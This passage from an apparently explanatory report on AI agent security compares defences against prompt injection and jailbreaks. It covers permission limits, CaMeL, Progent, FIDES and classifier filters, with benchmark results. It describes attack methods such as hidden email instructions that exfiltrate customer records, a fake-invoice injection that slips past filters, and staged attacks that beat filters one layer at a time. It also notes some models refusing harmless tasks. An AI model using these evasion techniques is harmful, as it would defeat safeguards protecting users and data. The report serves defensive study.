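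An agent that reads email is in the same position. When a stranger's email leads it to query the retailer's customer database, the database receives a valid request from an authorised program. Ordinary software usually addresses this by giving the deputy only the rights of whoever is asking. That isn't enough for an agent, because it reads the stranger's email on behalf of an employee. If it has all of that employee's rights, a successful injection lets the stranger use them. Least privilege therefore means giving the agent fewer rights than its user.

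Models still mistake text in the data they read for legitimate instructions often enough that limiting an agent's permissions matters. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent who else is invited to a networking event. The calendar contained a planted instruction to email a third person, disguised as an administrator's override, and the agent sent the email. The paper's search attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and about 5% of the time against GPT-5.

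### One injected email under four sets of permissions

Suppose a stranger writes to the retailer's support inbox to ask where a parcel is. Below the question, the stranger has hidden an instruction to look up the 50 most recent customers, send their names and addresses to an outside account, and then answer the question as normal. Suppose also that the model follows the hidden instruction every time.

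With full permissions, the assistant queries the database, emails the list and replies about the parcel. Staff see a polite answer to an ordinary question. The database and the mail server raise no alarm because the requests they handled were valid.

With read-only permissions, the assistant can search and write drafts, but an employee has to send them. It can still retrieve the 50 records and may paste them into its draft, where the employee has a chance to notice them. This protection takes some of an employee's time on every reply. Read-only permissions also have to exclude opening arbitrary web pages, because an agent can leak data by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

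A recipient allow-list lets the assistant write only to registered customers, so its message to the outside account fails. But anyone can register by placing an order. The attacker can do so and change the hidden text to ask for the customer list in the reply itself, which goes to a permitted address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that if a system controls only which services a program may use, and permits outgoing mail, an attacker can still use an injection to send sensitive data in a plausible email. Restricting each lookup to the sender's own record, as the retailer's threat table specifies, closes this gap because the assistant never obtains the other records.

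If the software needs an employee's approval before it sends a message, the outcome depends on the design of the approval screen and how carefully the employee reads it. If the screen shows the recipient and the full message, an attentive employee will see 50 strangers' addresses and refuse. If it shows only "Reply to customer?", the employee will probably approve.

### Permissions that follow the task

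A fixed list of permissions suits an assistant that does one job. A general assistant may need to send email for one request but not the next, so a list that covers every request will allow too much for most of them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a policy that changes as the agent works. The policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "post to Slack, but only to this person". Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

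In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Before an update takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can be satisfied, determines whether it would widen the agent's permissions. Progent automatically applies updates that narrow permissions and requires approval for any that widen them.

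In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy permits only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once.
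4. One of the recent messages contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model into proposing that the agent be allowed to send email, the solver detects another expansion. When the approver refuses, Progent blocks the call and returns an error.
5. The agent posts its summary, which the policy allows.

This guarantees that the set of actions open to the agent cannot grow without approval. But the solver can't distinguish a good expansion from a bad one. The legitimate request in step 2 and the malicious one in step 4 both come from an email and call for more tools. A company can have a person decide, refuse all expansions, or approve them all automatically. Automatic approval would leave the language model as the only check on what the policy adds.

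In the researchers' own tests, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that such guarantees depend heavily on the policies being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes writing them by hand. The same is true of every permission system, because the software enforces limits even when they are badly configured.

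### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains the parts. Suppose an employee of the retailer asks the assistant to answer Ms Ito's latest email with the status of her order:

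1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract the order number, look up the order, and send its status to Ms Ito.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a reading model that has no tools. This model returns the order number as a piece of data.
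4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The order's status might be readable by staff and by the customer who placed the order.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It sends the status only if the recipient is among the permitted readers.

A hidden instruction to email 50 customer records fails because the program has no step for it and the reading model has no tools. A subtler attack would make the reading model return another customer's order number, so that the program runs as planned but retrieves the wrong order. Willison's separation alone doesn't prevent this, because it protects the plan but not the data passing through it. CaMeL's tags would stop the program from sending the order to Ms Ito, because she isn't permitted to read another customer's order.

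CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan or send a value where the policy forbids it, even if the attacker completely controls the reading model's answers. This guarantee depends on the user's request being genuine, the interpreter working correctly, and the tags and policies being right. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the extracted values are true. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python, including error handling, make it hard to establish strong guarantees about information flow. For example, a program that stops only when a secret has a certain value reveals something about the secret by stopping.

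Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it eliminates nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Ma and colleagues found no successful attacks with CaMeL, but their agent completed only 26.3% of its tasks, compared with 66.7% without it. They ran it on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. CaMeL requires the model to write a correct program before it sees any of the data, which is probably harder for a weak model than working one step at a time.

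### Tracking where information came from

FIDES, published by Microsoft researchers in 2025, also labels data but lets the planning model decide each step as it goes. Each piece of data has a label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, a and b, the result takes the stricter label in each respect:

readers(a, b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b), and the result is trusted only if both a and b are.

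For example, suppose Ms Ito and staff may read her order, but only staff may read an internal note about a supplier. Only staff may then read a message that draws on both, so the assistant can't send it to Ms Ito, even if no individual sentence looks confidential.

The planning model's context has a label too. Once the planner reads a stranger's email, its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policy can block actions such as payments. The labels get stricter with everything the planner reads, so the agent could soon be unable to do anything useful. To avoid this, FIDES can store the email in a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the planner needs information from the email, a separate model can answer a narrow question, such as whether it is a complaint. An attacker may be able to falsify that answer, but a yes or no leaves little room for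 new instructions.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is a design rule that needs no special software. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities:

- to process untrusted input;
- to reach sensitive systems or private data;
- to change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task requires an agent to read untrusted text, access private data and send messages, a person should supervise the agent, or there should be another reliable check on its actions. The retailer's assistant reads strangers' emails, queries the customer database and sends replies. Removing any one of these abilities prevents an instruction hidden in an email from making the assistant send customer records to an attacker.

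The rule is easy to apply during design, but it mainly addresses data theft. An agent with no access to private data can still do harm if it reads untrusted text and can act on it, for example by posting spam from the company's account. The rule is also of little help for a support assistant whose ordinary work needs all three abilities.

### How the designs hold up against adaptive attacks

AutoDojo tests defences against an attacker who plants one piece of text where an agent will read it and learns only how many times it worked. The attacker doesn't know which defence is installed or what the user will ask for. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the scores of earlier attempts to guess what kind of defence is active and write a new injection. It does this six times for each target, starting from known attacks.

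The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, tested on 57 ordinary tasks and 389 attack cases in banking, travel and workplace chat. The static attack is the standard injection supplied with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | ASR, static attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
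| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

DataFilter and PIGuard try to remove injections from what the agent reads, while Progent and DRIFT restrict what it does. PIGuard stopped every static attack, but it also removed so much harmless text that the agent completed a third fewer tasks. With Progent, the agent completed only two fewer of the 57 tasks in this comparison. Across the five models tested, Progent lowered the completion rate by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points.

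AutoDojo sometimes scores below the static attack because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so Progent's figure on this model should be read as at least 8.2%.

The one successful attack traced in detail shows why filters fail. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static injection is an explicit instruction to the AI assistant to send money elsewhere first, and PIGuard deletes most of it. AutoDojo's version is an ordinary-looking invoice for a verification fee of 0.01, with a notice that the payee's account has changed. No sentence in it reads as a command to the agent, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker.

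Ma and colleagues don't explain how some attacks got past Progent, but the false invoice suggests one way they could work. The user has asked for a payment, so the policy has to allow one, and it can get the account number only from the invoice. If it accepts that number, it permits payment to the attacker. A rule that allows payments only to known suppliers would stop this, but it would also block the first payment to any new supplier.

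Restricting actions helped most when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. In the 42 such cases, AutoDojo succeeded 64.3% of the time against PIGuard and 9.5% against Progent. The researchers explain that such a request often justifies only reading, so the policy blocks any attempt to send or pay. However, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the agent's model, attacks on these open-ended tasks got past Progent 21.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for other tasks.

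These tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The attacks had only six rounds, compared with hundreds of attempts in the tests of trained models. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks against Progent and DRIFT running on one language model but reported results with another, so the attacks weren't tuned to the exact defences they faced. Nasr and colleagues, who used much stronger attackers, didn't test any defence that restricts an agent's actions. The AutoDojo team includes developers of PIGuard and DRIFT, but not of Progent or CaMeL.

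The benefit also depends on the model. Without any defence, AutoDojo succeeded in only 1.8% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5, so Progent could prevent few attacks. Progent reduced the rate to 0.5%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 63.2%.

### Tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text

Most AgentDojo tasks suit a defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance. An agent asked to pay a bill can work out from the request alone that it will read a file and then send money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require the agent to change its plan as it goes. They designed all 60 AgentDyn tasks, on which some models refused harmless work in the tests described earlier, to require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow, just as a shopper has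 to log in when a checkout page says to.

The table gives, for two of the models tested, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack and the success rate of a static attack. Tool Filter removes any tools that look unnecessary when the task begins.

| Defence | GPT-4o, tasks completed | GPT-4o, ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
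| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because its program is fixed before the agent reads anything. If the checkout page requires a code that the shop has just emailed, the program has no step for fetching it. Tool Filter fails similarly because it has already removed the email tool. Progent can add permissions during a task, but Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign them accurately when there were many tools. Its errors accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did better because it checks departures from the plan and can accept some of them.

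AgentDyn is close to a worst case, because every task in it was designed to need replanning. AgentDojo is close to the opposite extreme, because only about 6% of its tasks need it. A company could estimate its own losses by counting how many of its agent's tasks can't be planned from the request alone. Payroll runs and scheduled reports can mostly be planned this way, but shopping and customer support often can't.

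The low attack success rates in the table are weak evidence of security. An agent that completes no tasks has few chances to be hijacked, and Li and colleagues say that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They tested Meta-SecAlign, one of the models trained to resist injections, on the same tasks, and it completed 55.0% of them with an attack success rate of 9.0%. However, adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time in an earlier study, so these results are not enough to show that it offers the best compromise between completing tasks and resisting attacks.

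A newer defence called ROPE may reduce the loss of useful work. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on the AgentDyn tasks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of them without a defence and 43.3% with ROPE. Attacks on the protected agent succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Some of the same people developed ROPE and AutoDojo, so another team needs to confirm these results.

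### Harm within permitted actions

Limits on permissions control only what an agent does through its tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Progent therefore does not address attacks on the agent's text output. Suppose the retailer's assistant may only read emails and summarise them for staff. A customer could hide text in an email that makes the assistant write that a manager has already agreed to a full refund. An employee who trusts the summary would then pay the refund, even though the assistant used no forbidden tool. Limits on permissions would also not stop a medical assistant from giving a wrong diagnosis in its answer.

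CaMeL and FIDES can help a little, because they record that the claim came from a customer's email, and a screen could show that source beside the summary. The employee would still have to decide whether the claim is true. The retailer could help more by having staff check refunds against the manager's own record.

Permissions also don't limit how often an agent repeats an allowed action. An assistant that may issue refunds of up to $20 could issue a thousand unless the rules cap the daily total.

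### The cost of asking people

Human approval seems to solve many of these problems, since a person can allow an unexpected but sensible step and refuse a suspicious one, but it can involve too many requests. Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, reject approval of every tool call because it takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

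That figure is encouraging, but it's probably due in part to the benchmark. Progent asks for approval when an agent needs a permission that the original request didn't imply, and few AgentDojo tasks require one. A shopping or support agent would ask more often. In the AgentDyn tests, agents frequently stopped to ask for confirmation when they met an unexpected step, such as requesting a one-time code by email. Li and colleagues relied on agents finishing unaided, so they told the agents to complete every task without asking. Their results therefore don't show how well an agent would do with a person available to answer.

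People who see a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose the retailer's assistant asks for 100 approvals each working day and one request in 4,000 is malicious. An employee who approves everything unread will let a malicious request through about once every two months. The daily work does nothing to correct this habit, because the other 3,999 approvals are right and reading every request would take hours.

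Approval then works only as well as the employee checks each request. If an injection leads the agent to make a malicious request 10% of the time, and the employee approves 80% of such requests, the attack still succeeds 8% of the time. Showing more information on the screen helps only if it lets the employee judge the request. For example, an employee asked to approve a payment of 0.01 can't tell from an account number alone whether the account belongs to the supplier.

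A company can reserve employee approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and use fixed limits for the rest. The retailer could let its assistant send order updates without approval, but only to the customers who placed the orders, and require approval for a changed bank account or an unusually large refund. Employees would then see a few requests a day, each with a specific fact to check.

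## How much protection do the defences give together?

Adversarial training and access controls together stop more attacks than either does alone, but usually fewer than their separate failure rates suggest. Multiplying those rates gives the combined failure rate only if the two defences fail independently, and attackers look for attacks that get past both. Extra layers have raised the time an expert needs to break some chatbots' safeguards from minutes to hours, but British government testers have still broken every system they have tried.

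### How the threat model divides the work

For each harm in the threat model, the team can ask whether ordinary software could detect the harmful action. The retailer's database can detect a request for another customer's record, so the team should rely on the database's limit on lookups rather than on training, which would only make a leak less likely.

Rules can't stop other harms, such as the email assistant's false summary about a refund, because there is nothing for them to check. The retailer then depends on the model's training and on checks by its staff afterwards. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon needs no tool or database either, because the answer itself is harmful. Developers can add a filter that checks the answer, but the filter is usually another trained model that an attacker can fool.

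Many threats call for both access control and adversarial training. The assistant has to send mail to customers, so the access rules allow it, and training makes it less likely that a stranger's hidden text determines what the mail says. The threat model also covers how many attempts an attacker can make and how much damage one success would do. The team needs both pieces of information to decide how low the combined failure rate has to be.

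### Layers and repeated attempts in numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose that after training, the assistant still obeys 10% of injected instructions, and that its permissions leave 20% of the harmful actions possible. Harm requires both defences to fail, so

P(harm) = P(model obeys) × P(action is allowed, given that the model obeys).

If the two failures are independent, the result is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. If every instruction that fools the model also asks for an allowed action, the second factor is 1 and the result is 10%.

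Attackers make the defences fail together by choosing what to ask for. A stranger who learns that the assistant can't write to outside addresses will ask for something it can do, such as changing a delivery address. The permissions then block none of his emails. His success rate may even exceed 10%. That figure was an average over all kinds of instruction, and the tests of SecPO showed that injections close to the user's own request succeed more often. The permissions still help, because the actions they allow should do less damage.

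Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 2% per attempt, the chance is 87%. To keep it below 5%, the retailer would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 2,000. But real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who sends the same email 100 times may fail every time, and one who learns from each reply may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

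Detection can limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a separate 5% chance of alerting staff, who then stop the attacker for good. His chance of succeeding before staff catch him is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, even if he would otherwise have kept trying forever. Like account bans, this works only if staff can recognise him when he writes from a new address.

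Each layer also blocks some legitimate work. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of genuine emails and the permissions independently prevent 10% of legitimate tasks, the assistant fails at 14.5% of its legitimate work. A team can't keep adding layers until the risk disappears, because the assistant would become useless before then.

### Attacking a pipeline one layer at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline with two filters around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model. One filter checked each request before it reached the model, and the other checked the answer. Three ordinary jailbreak methods got no harmful answers to a set of clearly dangerous requests. The researchers then developed a separate way past each component and combined them into a staged attack, which succeeded on 71% of the same requests.

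The staged attack relied on knowing which component had refused. Suppose one trick in 1,000 gets past each of two filters, and each filter needs a different trick, but the tricks can be combined. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs about a million attempts on average. If he can see which filter stopped him, he can get past the first in about 1,000 attempts and then the second in another 1,000.

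The researchers also developed an attack on a substitute pipeline and transferred it to the target, where it succeeded 33% of the time. To save time, they chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual components, so the 33% figure doesn't quite represent an attacker with no inside information. Preparing the transferred attack took 15 hours on H100 chips, compared with 507 hours for the staged attack.

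These conditions favoured the defence in one respect, because the researchers set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless queries, far more than most services could accept. However, the filters were small general-purpose models not trained for the job, and the 71% figure is for the best of four versions of the attack. The filters still gave some protection, since the staged attack succeeded less often than the best ordinary method did on the model without filters.

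McKenzie and colleagues report that attacking one component at a time also exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. They advise developers to make all refusals look alike and to run every request through all the stages, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage blocked it. They also recommend keeping filters private and making them unlike any model an attacker could practise on. A filter that checks the answer as the model writes it would have stopped the transferred attack, though it might release the start of a harmful answer before blocking the rest.

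### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic uses filters of this kind, trained specifically to stop jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated example requests and answers from the list, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

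In automated tests with jailbreaks held back from training, the system refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary user traffic and use 23.7% more computation.

The researchers also invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. They offered up to $15,000 and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but a programming error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. The participants attacked an earlier prototype that refused ordinary requests far more often, so this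 result and the 0.38% describe different systems.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this design had weaknesses because neither classifier saw the whole conversation. An attacker could scatter a request among harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. These tricks also confuse the model. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the filters but receive a worse answer, though the difference between the two scores suggests that better attacks could reduce the answer's quality less.

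The new system starts with a probe like the one that detected sleeper agents, which needs almost no extra computation because it uses numbers the model already produces. The probe sends the most suspicious 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

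The table shows how the design developed. An attack counts as "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Added compute (first design = 100) | High-risk attacks found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
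| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the first design adds the 23.7% to inference compute that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%. But their own version of the first design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

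The gain in security is less certain than the saving in computation. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the newest system and found one high-risk attack. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. If attempts are independent and the new system is no more secure than the first, there is still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

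No tester in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs, but experts outside the programme found some for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A failed search by the programme's testers therefore doesn't prove that a system can withstand better-equipped attackers.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured whether their layers made the same mistakes, using about 7,000 conversations from testers whose attacks were not in the training data. The probe's scores matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, even though running two classifiers takes more compute. The attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker might find ones that get past both the probe and the classifier. Still, a second layer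 should help most if it relies on different information from the first. Permissions do this well, because the software that enforces them checks the action, however persuasive the text was.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, testers tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack.

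The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of defence, including safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (specialists who simulate attacks), says in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaking takes five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also says that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

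More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, differences in capability explained under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that a system's security depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into its safeguards.

Testers still broke well-defended systems in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a demonstration on another, unnamed system, which refused a dangerous request at first but gave detailed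 instructions after the team's algorithm had sent it thousands of automated prompts. In February the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a less useful measure of protection.

OpenAI has also automated its search for weaknesses, and says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The trade publication Forkast reports that the UK institute still found some in GPT-5.6 Sol. Penligent, a security vendor, interprets OpenAI's documentation to mean that the institute found them in every round of testing up to launch, and that some attacks took only hours but relied on extensive extra access.

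An attacker without that access or skill would have found the same model much harder to break. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques on each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results and defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field.

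| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

These costs apply only to known techniques, so a new attack could be cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that FAR.AI had also helped to test versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may have had a chance to prepare for similar methods. Even so, the differences between the models are large, and they matter because an attacker whom one company refuses can go to another. When all four models can supply the same dangerous information, the public's protection depends on the model with the weakest defences.

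### Measuring cost as well as success

A model with a lower attack success rate can still be cheaper to break, because the attacker's cost also depends on the price of each attempt. If independent attempts cost c each and succeed with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. A model that can be broken 10% of the time by an attack costing $5 therefore costs an average of $50 to break, while one that can be broken only 1% of the time, but by an attack costing one cent, costs $1.

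Other fields of security call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations in three kinds of jailbreak: the gradient attack GCG, the search method PAIR, and JailBroken, which tries ready-made templates such as role-play. The table shows results for the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Compute is in trillions of operations, and success rates are measured after ten steps.

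| Attack | Compute for 50% success, 0.5B | Compute for 50% success, 7B | Increase | Success rate, 0.5B | Success rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% | 97% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% | 94% |

PAIR and JailBroken succeed about equally often against the two models, but they need more than twice as much computation to break the larger one. The larger model resists GCG better on both measures. This adds little to its overall security, because an attacker can instead use a template, which takes about a seventeenth of the computation.

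Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the model's size. Nearly all of GCG's computation consists of running the target model, and each run of the larger model takes roughly 15 times as many operations, so attacking it would take much more computation even if it were no better at refusing. An attacker who runs the weights on his own hardware has to supply that computation, but someone who uses a company's service pays the company's price per query, which may bear little relation to the computation used.

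The study didn't include adaptive attacks, and the models were small. Counting operations also leaves out people's time, which the UK institute's figures measure. A developer can measure the effort behind an attack more fully by recording operations, people's time and the number of queries, since a monitoring system can detect queries. For the email assistant, the number of suspicious emails an attack needs may matter more than the amount of computation.

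### When one defence weakens another

Training against one kind of attack can make another more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on attacks in ordinary language. The success rate of PAIR, which writes that kind of attack, fell from 98% to 75%. But GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, probably because its strings look nothing like the training attacks.

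Adversarial training can also expose private information. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, the answer reveals whether the person in the record was a patient there. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six methods of training robust classifiers, and all six leaked more about membership than ordinary training did.

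The leak arises because adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer steady around each training example, and this steadiness carries over only partly to new examples. An attacker can alter a record slightly and guess that it was in the training data only if the answer holds. Suppose the answer holds for 90% of training records and 50% of others. If half the records the attacker tests were in the training data, the guesses will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Song and colleagues found that the leakage was related to how well robustness carried over to new data, the size of the changes allowed in training, and the model's capacity.

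*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) later showed that earlier tests of membership inference may severely understate the risk. Some used only neural networks to carry out the attack and reported averages that hid the most exposed individuals. Under stronger attacks, existing defences against membership inference were also less effective than their developers had reported. A company that trains a robust classifier on sensitive records should therefore run its own privacy test with current attacks, and check individual records as well as the average. These studies don't show whether training an email assistant to resist injections has the same effect.

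*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu et al., 2024) presents Def\Con, a method for predicting which defences interfere with each other. Unlike a simple rule based only on whether two defences act at the same stage of development, Def\Con also takes into account how each defence works. When two defences act at the same stage, it checks whether the second makes changes throughout the data or model, which could undo the first, or only local ones. When they act at different stages, it checks whether the first depends on a weakness that the second removes.

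Watermarks are an example of the second kind of conflict. To prove ownership of a model, a developer can watermark it by planting a harmless backdoor with a secret trigger. Training that resists poisoning may then remove that backdoor. In the researchers' tests, Def\Con predicted conflicts more accurately than the simple rule.

Permissions should combine well with adversarial training because they leave the model unchanged and don't depend on any weakness in it. A team that combines two training methods should test the finished model against every threat that either method addresses, since the second may have undone some of the protection from the first.

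### Whether to spend on the model or on restrictions

Developers with limited budgets have to choose between improving the model and restricting what it can do. The case for restrictions assumes that attackers will always be able to fool the model, as David C believes of prompt injection. The 12 defences broken in *The Attacker Moves Second* support this view, as does the UK institute's record of breaking every system it has tested. CaMeL's guarantee holds even if an attacker fools the model that reads untrusted data, and in the AutoDojo tests, far fewer attacks succeeded when the agent's tools were restricted than when its input was filtered.

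Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of fooling a trained model, but they don't weaken a correct rule that the database enforces. More computing power doesn't help the attacker get past such a rule either.

The opposing view is that restrictions alone make an agent useless and that the model itself must improve. An agent protected by CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, which require replanning. SecPO stopped most adaptive attacks with no clear loss of ordinary ability. Trained safeguards are also the main defence when the answer itself is harmful, and Anthropic's newest classifiers refuse only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

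The UK AI Security Institute adds that safeguards can be worthwhile even if attackers eventually break them, because they can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available. This gives defenders time to repair vulnerable systems. The argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for theft of the retailer's customer list, which an attacker needs to steal only once.

Neither side's evidence is conclusive. These tests of SecPO and of the restrictions on an agent's tools did not include human attackers, who did best against the 12 defences.

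The invented figures from earlier suggest which defence to improve first. If the model fails 10% of the time, the permissions fail 20% of the time and the failures are independent, halving either rate reduces the combined rate from 2% to 1%. But an attacker who asks only for permitted actions succeeds 10% of the time, and removing half of those actions doesn't change that, because he can ask for one of the others. Halving the model's failure rate would halve his success rate. Removing a permission is therefore most valuable when it rules out the most damaging action. Once the worst actions are gone, training reduces the harm from those the agent still needs.

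The best use of money also depends on who is spending it. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't know which records each of its customers' employees is allowed to see, so it has to make the model harder to fool. The retailer can do little about the base model beyond choosing a good one and fine-tuning it, but it can restrict what its database releases.

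## What do laws and standards require, and what do organisations do?

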